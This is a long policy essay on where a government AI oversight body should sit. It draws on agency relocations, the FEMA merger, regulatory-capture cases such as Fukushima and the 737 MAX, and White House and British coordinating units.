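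By June 2022, both bodies had more staff than before the move. The loss of experience lasted longer. Over three years, the number of staff with more than two years' service fell by 64% at one and 78% at the other. A shortage of managers also slowed the recovery, because managers were needed to choose new recruits.

The work suffered while the posts were empty. The Economic Research Service's journal articles and research reports fell by half between fiscal 2018 and 2020, Government Executive (2023) reported. The typical competitive grant at the other agency took 235 days to process, up from 205. But because a statute required regular outlook reports on farm markets, the economists put those ahead of other research and kept producing them. CAISI's duties are mostly not in statute, so if it lost half its staff, no law would require the remaining staff to keep particular tests going.

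GAO had no comparison group, both agencies were already shrinking before the announcement, and the pandemic later disrupted work everywhere. But neither the earlier shrinkage nor the pandemic explains why departures in the year of the move were roughly four to five times the previous year's. According to GAO, the department had expected to save more than $300 million over 15 years, but Federal News Network reported that the department's analysis left out the cost of losing staff.

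The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, lost an even larger share of the people it asked to move. In 2019 the Interior Department announced that it would move most of the bureau's Washington headquarters posts to western states. According to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management*, 41 of the 176 staff asked to move accepted and 135 left their posts. In a January 2020 count that GAO also reports, 90 of 179 had accepted, so an agency shouldn't rely on early promises to move. Headquarters vacancies rose from 121 to 326 in eight months, then fell to 142 by May 2021. Hiring restrictions account for some of the delay in filling them.

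GAO also interviewed 13 of the bureau's staff. Some said that departing colleagues had left no guidance on how to do their jobs, and that one office had based decisions on outdated policies. Another office coped well because it had kept good records and trained successors. In September 2021 a new interior secretary announced that the headquarters would return to Washington. The bureau had therefore lost most of the affected staff for an arrangement that lasted about two years.

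### How long a 100-person unit takes to recover

This hypothetical example uses realistic numbers based on the Agriculture Department figures. An AI unit of 100 people loses half of them in a move. It can then hire 25 people a year, who start at the end of each year. That is a quarter of its original size, roughly what the two research agencies managed in 2021. Each year, 10% of its staff leave, about the rate at those agencies before the move.

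After one year, 5 of the 50 remaining staff have left and 25 people have joined, which makes 70. After two years the unit has 70 × 0.9 + 25 = 88 people, and after three it is back to 100. From then on it hires only to replace those who leave.

| | Staff | Staff with over two years' service |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 100 | 73 |
| Just after the move | 50 | 36 |
| Year 1 | 70 | 36 |
| Year 2 | 88 | 36 |
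| Year 3 | 100 | 36 |
| Year 4 | 100 | 51 |
| Year 5 | 100 | 64 |
| Year 6 | 100 | 73 |

The number of experienced people does not rise for three years, because the new recruits need that long to pass the two-year mark. Full recovery takes six years, although headcount recovers in three. Compared with not moving, the unit loses nearly 90 person-years of work in the first three years. The Institute for Government's productivity formula, which ignores departures, would give a loss of about three person-years.

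The result depends heavily on hiring and turnover. If only a quarter of staff left in the move, the unit would be back to 100 people within two years. If it could hire only 15 people a year, it would need seven years. AI specialists may also leave faster than agricultural economists. If 20% left each year, a unit hiring 25 people a year would take five years to regain its size. A unit hiring 15 a year never would, because it would stop growing at 75 people, when annual departures (20% of 75) equal hires.

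Losing half the staff is a pessimistic estimate for a transfer between two departments in the same city, since nobody has to relocate. But specialists with several job offers might leave over a change of boss or mission that an agricultural economist would put up with.

### The Homeland Security merger

The Department of Homeland Security shows what can happen when most employees keep their jobs but get a new boss. Congress created the department in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, and in 2003 it absorbed 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees. One was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had been independent, with a director who reported to the president. In the new department, FEMA's head reported to a secretary whose first concern was terrorism. The department also moved some of FEMA's disaster preparedness work, and the related grants, to other offices.

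When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005, FEMA's response failed badly. Congressional inquiries found that the agency had gone into the storm with many vacant posts and had lost much of its senior experience. The merger was not the only cause, because several of FEMA's top leaders were political appointees with little background in disasters, which could have happened in an independent agency too. But the merger weakened two of the things that Gailmard and Patty think keep experts in government. FEMA's specialists had less say over disaster policy, and their jobs looked less secure because Congress had let the new department write its own rules on pay and discipline, which unions spent years fighting in court.

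In 2006 Congress partly reversed the merger without taking FEMA out of the department. It returned the preparedness work to FEMA, restricted the secretary's power to transfer the agency's functions again, and required the agency's head to have emergency management experience. It also authorised bonuses to recruit and keep staff. A legislature that wanted to put an AI unit inside a large department could include such protections from the start.

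### Contractor-run laboratories

The US government can also avoid the pay rules by using specialists who work outside the civil service. It funds several dozen research centres that universities, companies or nonprofits run under long-term contracts. The California Institute of Technology, for example, manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The staff work for the contractor, so federal hiring procedures and salary scales do not apply.

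The Federation of American Scientists proposes such a laboratory for AI, sponsored by the Commerce Department. It would evaluate models, develop the science behind the tests and advise on export controls. A small version would have dozens of researchers and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example of a larger one is the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is under $200,000 per employee for everything, including computers, so even a contractor would need considerably more money per head to compete with AI companies. The proposal also relies partly on attracting researchers with the freedom to work on basic questions and publish the answers, which companies often don't allow. Some researchers have already taken large pay cuts to move to universities for that freedom.

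The main objection is that the government gives up direct control. A department cannot simply order a contractor's researcher to switch tests, as it could with its own employee. The proposal cites advice that good sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. That may suit basic science better than an emergency when officials need an answer by the evening. After concerns about its management of such laboratories, the Energy Department tightened its oversight and then faced complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also questioned whether departments consider alternatives before renewing these contracts, and whether the laboratories drift into work outside their original purpose.

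Setting up a laboratory takes about 18 months from the first announcement, and companies would release several generations of models in that time. The laboratory could then run tests and draft standards, but officials would still have to decide whether to fine a company or block a release.

The proposal would keep an expanded CAISI to oversee the laboratory. This fits federal rules, which require a sponsor to show that it has enough expertise of its own to judge the work. If higher salaries at the laboratory drew away CAISI's best people, Commerce would be paying for results that nobody on its staff could check.

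## Capture by industry, by the host or by politicians

An oversight body can last for decades and keep its specialists, yet still make decisions that suit the companies it oversees. People usually call this capture, but they also apply the word to regulators that were only slow, underfunded or mistaken. A stricter definition helps separate these cases.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* gave the theory its best-known form. One of his examples was occupational licensing. A rule that keeps newcomers out of an occupation is worth a lot to each existing member and costs each customer only a little, so the members organise and lobby while most customers never notice. Politicians who want votes and money side with the members. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their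 benefit.

He also thought that researchers could work out the real purpose of a regulation by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this shortcut. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They want three things from anyone who alleges it:

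- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward what the industry wants
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Few cases meet this standard. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission because the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. The letter is only one interested lawyer's prediction, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry to routes until deregulation, probably comes closest to a proven American case, but they find the evidence of industry action elusive even there.

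The public interest is just as hard to define. Engstrom (2013) points out that any claim of capture assumes some view of what policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests deriving the public interest from statutes that have survived court challenges. That could work for the EU's AI Office, which has the AI Act to enforce. It helps much less with CAISI, because Congress has not decided how dangerous a model must be before someone stops its release.

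Accusations of capture from interested parties are weak evidence too. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 regulations and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether it showed capture, even when they defined capture the same way, and those that didn't get what they wanted were more likely to say it did.

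Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter express this as an inequality in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its ordinary costs and *C* the loss that capture causes. Capture is strong if *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, where *η* is the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Suppose *B* is 100, *K* is 60 and *η* is zero. If *C* is 25, the public is still 15 better off with the regulation, so capture is weak and it makes sense to repair the regulator. If *C* is 50, the public is 10 worse off, so capture is strong and it makes sense to abolish or replace the regulator. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

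Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think companies now more often push for weaker rules or less enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. Either could happen with frontier AI. Expensive mandatory tests could shut out start-ups, and an overseer that never objects to a release could give the public false confidence.

### Three sources of pressure

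Industry capture often starts because officials need to know how an industry works and what it could change, and the companies may be the only ones who know. The officials meet company engineers often, receive the companies' data along with the companies' interpretation of it, and may gradually adopt the engineers' view of the subject. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. Officials who hope to work in the industry later have another reason not to antagonize it. If the regulator acts anyway, companies can sue it or complain to the legislators who set its budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats of budget cuts when the agency pursued aggressive rules, according to Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010).

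A host department can produce the same decisions without any company asking for them. Suppose a department's main job is to help an industry grow. Its minister can count new plants or exports but not the accidents that the safety staff prevented, so budgets and promotions tend to go to the people who deliver growth. When the safety unit wants to delay a project, the request goes to a manager who will have to answer for the delay, and after several refusals the staff may stop asking. Barkow cites Eric Biber's research on the US Forest Service, which favoured timber production over conservation partly because timber was easier to measure.

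The government of the day may direct the overseer by choosing its head, setting its budget and deciding what it can publish. Ministers often don't have to give an order, because a head they can dismiss at any time will try to guess what they want. Elections are meant to provide some political direction, so if voters choose a government that promised lighter rules, officials who apply them are doing their job. But if ministers suppress or rewrite technical findings, voters can't judge whether the lighter rules were wise.

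Political direction can affect an agency independently of industry influence. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how the US mine safety agency responded to accidents. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, the study found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond any influence from the mining industry.

| Source of pressure | Evidence that would point to it | Effect of moving the overseer out of its department |
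|---|---|---|
| Industry capture | Companies lobby, offer jobs or threaten to withhold information, and a softer decision follows | Small, if the overseer still depends on the same companies |
| Host dominance | Managers responsible for growth overrule safety staff, with or without company pressure | Large, because those managers lose their authority |
| Political direction | Decisions or publications change when ministers do, or after an instruction from above | Small, if the same politicians choose the new head |

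One event can involve more than one of these pressures. The Trump administration's ban on CAISI publishing its assessments was political direction. If companies worked to bring it about, it was also industry capture, but the ban alone doesn't prove that they did.

### Four bodies with two jobs

Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted private nuclear power and protected the public from radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the safety staff tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry. In 1961 the commission put its regulators under a separate director, and in 1963 it moved them to another site, but they still answered to the same commissioners. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems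 would work, although the commission had discouraged its witnesses from contradicting its policy.

The commission itself asked in 1973 for a law separating safety regulation from development, and President Ford signed one in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety, and a new energy research agency, which took over development, began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The research agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The separation ended the formal conflict, but an inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator. Host dominance explains this case better than industry capture, because Congress had told the original commission to promote the industry.

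Japan had a similar arrangement until 2012. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency sat inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials rotated between the two. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. The safety agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power to the plant, but the agency had not made TEPCO fix the problem.

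The commission used the term "regulatory capture" and partly blamed the agency's lack of expertise. TEPCO knew more than its regulator, so it could argue for delay or weaker rules without much challenge. Another inquiry found that safety officials had asked power companies to send employees to public meetings to support nuclear projects. That looks more like a ministry pursuing its own mission than industry capture. Japan probably had both industry capture and dominance by the host ministry.

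In September 2012 Japan set up a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, with restrictions on staff returning to bodies that promote nuclear power. It made existing reactors meet tougher standards before they could restart. In 2024 it rejected one, Tsuruga 2, because the owner could not rule out an active fault underneath. A 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the authority's independence and openness but called for better inspections and more skilled staff. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the separation, since the law and public opinion changed at the same time.

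The US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and policed safety on their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The next month, the department's inspector general reported that staff in a Louisiana office of the agency had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

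The presidential commission on the spill gave more weight to the service's dependence on revenue and its lack of skills. The service had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, and their training had not kept up with deepwater drilling. Christopher Carrigan's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book adds that voters also pressed the service to favour the industry, as did legislators, who had given it aims that could conflict. The gifts and job offers that look like industry capture may not explain most of the service's behaviour.

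By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the service into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. All three stayed under the interior secretary, although the commission had wanted a more independent safety agency whose head served a fixed term. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Separation did not prevent political direction either. In 2019 the first Trump administration relaxed parts of a drilling safety rule that the bureau had issued in 2016.

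Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) legal duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a fatal airline crash. But the FAA still relied on Boeing for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. US law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw Boeing's unit of about 1,500 people. During development, Boeing gave more power to software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

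A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In Boeing's 2016 survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. However, an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary judged the certification system effective and recommended that the FAA keep delegating certification work.

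Congress continued to let company employees do certification work for the FAA, but a law passed in December 2020 gave the agency more control over which employees could do it and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's failure to train and supervise its factory workers, and named weak FAA oversight as a contributing cause. Removing the FAA's statutory duty to promote aviation had not made it less dependent on Boeing's staff.

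All four bodies faced inquiries after a disaster or public scandal. Other bodies may have combined promotion and safety for decades without a disaster or scandal, and so never faced an inquiry. The cases therefore show how a dual mission can go wrong, but not how likely it is to do so.

### Barkow's safeguards

Legislators who fear capture often turn to removal protection, which Barkow thinks is useful but insufficient. Officials usually resign if a president asks them to, and most share the outlook of the president who chose them. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of only 20 months to get majorities from their own party on independent commissions. Companies can also put pressure on an agency through Congress, which can cut the agency's budget whether or not the president can dismiss its head.

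Her main example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972 to protect people from dangerous products. Its commissioners had seven-year terms and removal protection, and its rules were exempt from White House cost-benefit review. But between 1975 and 1990 its budget fell by 60% after inflation and its staff by 41%. Congress had also told it to invite outsiders to draft safety standards, hoping to involve consumers, but drafting a standard was so expensive that most of the participants were industry groups.

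Barkow proposes other safeguards, which she calls equalizing factors. An agency could fund itself with compulsory fees from the companies it oversees, so it would not have to ask Congress for money every year. But fees can backfire if companies can choose their regulator. Two US banking regulators, for example, competed for fee-paying banks by overriding state consumer protection laws.

Employment rules can require an agency's leaders to have relevant expertise and bar them from working for regulated companies for a year or two after they leave. Barkow acknowledges that strict rules deter good candidates. That would be a serious problem for an AI overseer, because many of the other jobs open to its specialists are at the companies it tests.

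She also looks at an agency's relations with other parts of government. Its safeguards do little if a department with closer ties to industry can veto its decisions. Letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules makes capture harder, since a company would have to win over many enforcers from different political parties.

Her remaining safeguards are political. An agency needs the power to collect and publish information that voters will care about, and preferably the right to testify to Congress without White House clearance. It can also have a full-time advocate for the public, with a budget and staff. Many American states have such advocates in hearings on electricity or telephone prices, and studies have found lower prices where they take part. A public advocate might have been useful in 2026, when the White House was considering a working group on AI oversight. Data & Society's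 *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that only government and industry would reportedly have seats.

These safeguards are easier to build into a new agency than to add to an old one. In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), Bagley replies to Barkow that Congress might take a very long time to reform an agency that industry has already captured, because it would need good information about the problem and the will to act on it. Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed research on how regulators' structure affects their behaviour and found that the effects of removal protection and separate funding depend on the political setting.

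In *Designing Agency Independence*, Metzger (2011) expected the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to test such ideas. Congress funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it would not need annual appropriations. Independent funding protects an agency from a hostile Congress, but not from its own head. In 2025, an acting director chosen by President Trump told staff to stop most of their work and declined to request the bureau's next payment.

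### Access that companies can withdraw

AI overseers are in a weaker position than the regulators in the four cases. The FAA had a legal right to Boeing's information and still missed a critical change. CAISI and UK AISI test models under agreements that the companies can leave, so they could lose access to a company's next model if they publish a result it dislikes.

Suppose the head of a testing body expects to test eight more models from one company and values each test at 1. The team finds an embarrassing flaw, and the head values publishing it at 2. If there is a 30% chance that the company would then end the agreement, the expected loss from publishing is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the head keeps quiet. This would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the company has done nothing to influence the decision. If the body had a legal right of access, the risk of losing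 the tests would fall to nearly zero and the head would publish.

The real risk of withdrawal may be much lower than 30%. A company that left would attract bad publicity and lose the benefit of the government's classified knowledge of threats. It might also fear retaliation, since the Commerce Department had already used export controls against Anthropic. But a testing body could become cautious about upsetting companies even if it thought withdrawal was unlikely, especially if only a handful of them build the models it tests.

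Some of these companies have asked for binding rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses OpenAI's June 2026 plan to make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before a frontier model is released. Under the plan, CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed testing. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, much would depend on whether government or company staff did the testing.

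Large companies' requests for regulation are consistent with Stigler's theory. Khan notes that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan could be a costly barrier for start-ups trying to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays. The plan would also replace state AI laws with federal ones. If Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working tests, companies would face less oversight for a time, as they would under corrosive capture.

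None of this proves capture. The companies made their proposals openly, and the June executive order still left testing voluntary, so there was no policy shift to attribute to them. They also disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a release, whereas Barkow designed her safeguards for industries that push in one direction. The companies' request for regulation is better evidence that legal access is politically possible than that they have captured anyone.

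Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it will measure. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved, and suggests public consultation on changes to binding rules to guard against this.

There is a good argument for keeping overseers close to companies anyway. Nolan McCarty, in another chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, shows that regulators of a complex industry may make decisions that seem to favour it even when they are pursuing the public interest, because they need information that only the companies have. The public may still do better than under a ban or with no regulation. Aviation offers some support. US airlines share reports of their employees' mistakes with the FAA, which generally doesn't punish honest errors, and regulators learn of hazards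 they would otherwise discover only after a crash. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic has uncovered vulnerabilities that an outsider with only the public version of a model might have missed.

The closeness did the most harm in Japan, where the regulator could not check what TEPCO told it. UK AISI has specialists who can run their own tests, so it can work closely with companies at less risk. Khan argues that the US government could likewise acquire the access, methods and talent to evaluate models itself. She thinks this might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover. But if Congress moved CAISI further from the companies without giving it a legal right to see their models, CAISI could lose their cooperation and have no other way to get the information.

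## A coordinating office at the centre of government

A testing body that companies can shut out needs another way to get their cooperation. A call from someone who speaks for the president or prime minister often works, which is part of the appeal of a central office. Supporters of such an office argue that frontier AI risk crosses departments, that only the centre can settle the resulting disputes, and that being close to the head of government lets the office act quickly.

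Risk crosses departments because one model can have many dangerous abilities. A model that finds flaws in software concerns the Treasury if the software runs banks and the Energy Department if it runs power stations, and the same model may be capable enough in biology to concern health officials. Departments could coordinate in pairs, but the six bodies in the June order's section on frontier models form 15 pairs, and thirty agencies would form 435, whereas a coordinator needs only one link to each agency.

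A coordinating office with a dozen staff can't examine a model itself, so it has to rely on departments for facts, and a department that wants to win an argument can choose which facts to send. The office could hire its own testers, but government has so few specialists that they would probably come from the unit that already does the testing. The reported plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, for example, would have taken them from a staff of about 30.

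Departments are also bad at settling disputes by themselves. Commerce can't give the Pentagon an order, so when officials disagreed in 2026 about whether testing belonged with the NSA or CAISI, neither side could end the argument. The president could, or an aide whom both sides believed spoke for him. Departments sometimes sign agreements with each other, and Congress can assign a job by law, but both usually take months.

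However, winning an argument inside the government does not give a central office power over a company. If the office wants a model withdrawn, it has to find a department with a suitable law and persuade the department's head to use it. Commerce had such a law when it acted against Mythos and Fable. If no department has one, the office can only ask the company to withdraw the model.

The claim about speed is the easiest to believe. A warning from CAISI has to get past Commerce officials who may be busy, sceptical or worried about trade, while an adviser who works near the president can deliver it the same afternoon. But a president's attention moves on, and departments then send junior people to the office's meetings and start taking decisions without consulting it. The office still exists, but hardly anyone acts on its requests.

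### Six White House offices

| Office | Legal basis | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion | Executive order | 1998–2000 | Closed after finishing its job |
| Office of Homeland Security | Executive order | 2001–2003 | A new department took over most of its work |
| Cybersecurity coordinator | President's decision | 2009–2018 | The national security adviser abolished the post |
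| Global health security directorate | President's decision | 2016–2018 | The national security adviser merged it into another directorate |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Statute | 2021 onwards | Still working in late 2026 |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | Statute | 2023 onwards | Lost its staff in 2025; the law remains |

The Year 2000 council is the best American example of a central office that did what its founder wanted. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could have treated 2000 as 1900. In February 1998 Bill Clinton set up the council and put John Koskinen, a former senior official in the White House budget office, in charge. Koskinen worked with a handful of staff and with representatives from more than 30 agencies. The agencies repaired their own computers, while Koskinen found out which were behind and got their superiors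 to press them. The budget office helped by publishing each agency's progress every quarter. About a third of the government's most important systems were ready in early 1998, and nearly all were by December 1999.

The council had no power over private companies, so it worked through trade associations. It soon found that companies were afraid they would be sued if they discussed their problems. Koskinen could ask for legal protection for companies and money for federal repairs, but only Congress could provide them. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that limited the use of companies' statements about their readiness as evidence against them. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for the repairs.

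Very little failed on 1 January 2000, and the council closed within months. It is hard to say how much credit the council deserves, because countries that had done far less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Its job was also unusually easy, because everyone knew the deadline, programmers knew how to fix the fault, and no company wanted its computers to break down. With frontier AI, nobody knows when the emergency will come, the tests are still being developed, and a delay that makes a model safer may cost its developer money.

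The Office of Homeland Security had a much harder time, despite strong initial backing from the president. George W. Bush created it by executive order in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, and chose Tom Ridge, a friend and former governor, to run it. Ridge could advise on departments' budgets and call meetings, but could not give their staff orders. When he proposed merging the agencies that police the border, the departments that housed them resisted, and the plan stalled. Ridge also declined to testify formally to Congress, arguing that he was a presidential adviser, which annoyed the legislators whose help he needed.

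In June 2002 Bush proposed a full department instead. A few White House aides had designed it in secret, and most cabinet members learned of it shortly before the public did. The episode shows that the centre of government can act quickly when the president wants it to, since the secretaries would probably have blocked the plan in an open process. But that speed left the planners little time to consider how the merger would affect agencies such as FEMA.

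Two other offices ended within days of each other in May 2018 because they had lost the president's interest. John Bolton, Donald Trump's new national security adviser, abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator. His staff argued that it duplicated the work of two other senior officials. Bolton also merged the global health security directorate into one that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Barack Obama had set up the global health directorate after the West African Ebola epidemic, and its head left the White House after the merger.

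Officials still disagree about how much the health merger mattered. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, wrote in March 2020 that closing it had slowed the response to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who led the merged team, replied that the same work had continued with less duplication. Both had an obvious interest in the answer, and nobody can test how the old directorate would have performed. But the episode does show how easily an adviser can remove a central unit. Joe Biden restored the directorate in January 2021, again under Cameron, so the government had to rebuild the team during the kind of emergency it was created to handle.

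### What a statute adds

Congress replaced the cybersecurity coordinator with a National Cyber Director, in a defence law that took effect in January 2021. The Senate must confirm the director, who can have up to 75 staff, reviews departments' cybersecurity budgets and recommends changes. Chris Inglis took office that summer but had almost no budget until November, when an infrastructure law provided $21 million. The post had no confirmed holder for most of 2023 and the first half of 2025. It still survived a change in the president's party, and Sean Cairncross, who took over in August 2025, has a role in the 2026 task force.

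A law gave the pandemic office much less protection. Congress created the office in December 2022, and it opened the following summer under Paul Friedrichs, a retired air force general. After Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, its staff left and the administration did not replace them. By the middle of that year the office was barely functioning, though Congress had not repealed any part of the law.

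Senate confirmation may partly explain why the cyber office survived while the pandemic office lost its staff, because a president can fill the pandemic job, or leave it vacant, without involving senators. The cyber office also had sponsors in Congress who had served on the commission that proposed it, and was backed by companies that wanted a single point of contact. Trump's supporters, by contrast, associated pandemic policy with lockdowns and vaccine rules. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that an AI office would need supporters outside the White House as well as a law.

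A central office that has lost most of its staff can recover. In 1993 Clinton cut the staff of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, another central office with a statute, from 146 to 25. Three years later, with an election coming and teenage drug use rising, he appointed Barry McCaffrey, a general, to lead the office and let him rebuild it. The office still had the legal power to certify whether departments were requesting enough money to fight drugs, and in 1997 McCaffrey refused to certify the Pentagon's request. That is about as strong a power as a central office gets, but it applies only to departments, and the office can't fine people who sell drugs.

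### Research on czars

The title of czar makes the heads of such offices sound more powerful than they are. The political scientists Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos examined several in *Czars in the White House* (2015), from the energy czars of the 1970s to Obama's appointees. They argue that czars are an ordinary management tool, which presidents use to run a complicated government and to make progress when Congress is polarised. In *The President's Czars* (2012), Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell object that many czars influence policy without Senate confirmation and avoid questions from Congress, so nobody outside the White House can hold them to account.

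Both can be right, since an arrangement that helps a president manage departments may be bad for accountability. For AI, the objection seems strongest where a czar deals directly with companies. A meeting between an adviser and a chief executive may leave no public record, whereas a formal order from a department can be read by anyone and challenged in court by the company.

Richard Nixon's energy czars are a useful comparison. John Love, a former governor, resigned in December 1973 after about five months as energy adviser, complaining that he could hardly get the president's attention. His successor, William Simon, had Nixon's backing and ran a new Federal Energy Office, which directed supplies of fuel under a law that Congress had passed the week before. The law gave Simon a power over oil companies that Love had lacked. Because Simon gained the president's attention and legal power at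 the same time, we can't tell which contributed more to his success. That success was also limited, and many economists think the allocation rules made the queues at petrol stations longer.

### Britain's central units

British prime ministers can set up a central unit even more easily than presidents can, and they have often done so. Edward Heath created the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971 to give the whole cabinet advice that did not come from a department. It had fewer than 20 professional staff, about half of them from outside the civil service, and its first head was Victor Rothschild, a zoologist who had run research at Shell. The unit lasted through two changes of party, longer than one would expect from the argument about a leader's attention. Serving the whole cabinet probably helped, because the unit still had ministers to advise when any one politician left.

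The review staff made enemies anyway. In 1977 it proposed deep cuts to the diplomatic service, which the Foreign Office never forgave, and in 1982 someone leaked its paper on options for replacing much of the National Health Service with private insurance. Margaret Thatcher, who already had her own policy unit in Downing Street, abolished the review staff after winning the 1983 election. Few people will defend a unit that gives unwelcome advice if it runs no programme that voters would miss.

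Tony Blair's Social Exclusion Unit, set up in December 1997, shows how a central unit can start a programme without running it. The unit studied problems that fell between departments, and in 1998 it recommended cutting the number of people sleeping on the streets of England by two thirds. A separate Rough Sleepers Unit, inside a department and with its own budget, ran the programme. The official count fell from 1,850 in 1998 to 532 in 2001, ahead of schedule, though some charities doubted the later figure. In 2002 the Social Exclusion Unit moved from the Cabinet Office to the deputy prime minister's department, further from Blair, and in 2006 the government replaced it with a smaller task force.

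The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit stayed closer to the leader it served. Michael Barber ran it from 2001 with around 40 staff and concentrated on about 20 targets for hospitals, schools, crime and transport. The unit collected figures, sent teams to find out why a target was slipping, and presented the results to Blair at regular meetings, where the responsible minister had to explain them. Hospital waiting times in England fell sharply. In 2008, Carol Propper and colleagues compared them with waiting times in Scotland, where ministers did not impose the same targets, and concluded that England's approach had shortened waits. They assessed the whole system of targets and penalties, so the unit deserves only part of the credit.

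Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found in 2006 that the system also encouraged cheating. Some ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the eight-minute target. A delivery unit for AI would create the same temptation if it counted completed model tests, because a department could meet the target by running easier tests.

David Cameron's coalition closed the Delivery Unit in 2010, but Cameron later set up an implementation unit. Boris Johnson asked Barber for advice and created another delivery unit in 2021. Prime ministers evidently find the function useful enough to keep recreating it, but each new unit must again recruit staff and persuade departments to take it seriously.

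The Frontier AI Taskforce used its closeness to the prime minister differently. Rishi Sunak's government announced it in April 2023 with £100 million, and in June appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, who reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary. That month Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early access to their models, and several well-known academics soon agreed to advise the taskforce. According to the taskforce's first progress report, published in September, the technology department had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when Hogarth arrived. In November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

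The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed the taskforce's staff and held its budget, so the taskforce was never purely a central office. That may be the main reason it lasted. Sunak's interest brought in money, recruits and promises from companies faster than a new unit in a young department could have managed alone. The department gave the work a base that did not depend on him, and the institute no longer needed him when he lost the election in July 2024. The timing was also lucky, because Sunak wanted something to announce at the international AI summit he was hosting at Bletchley Park, and the summit gave the taskforce a fixed deadline.

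### David Sacks as AI czar

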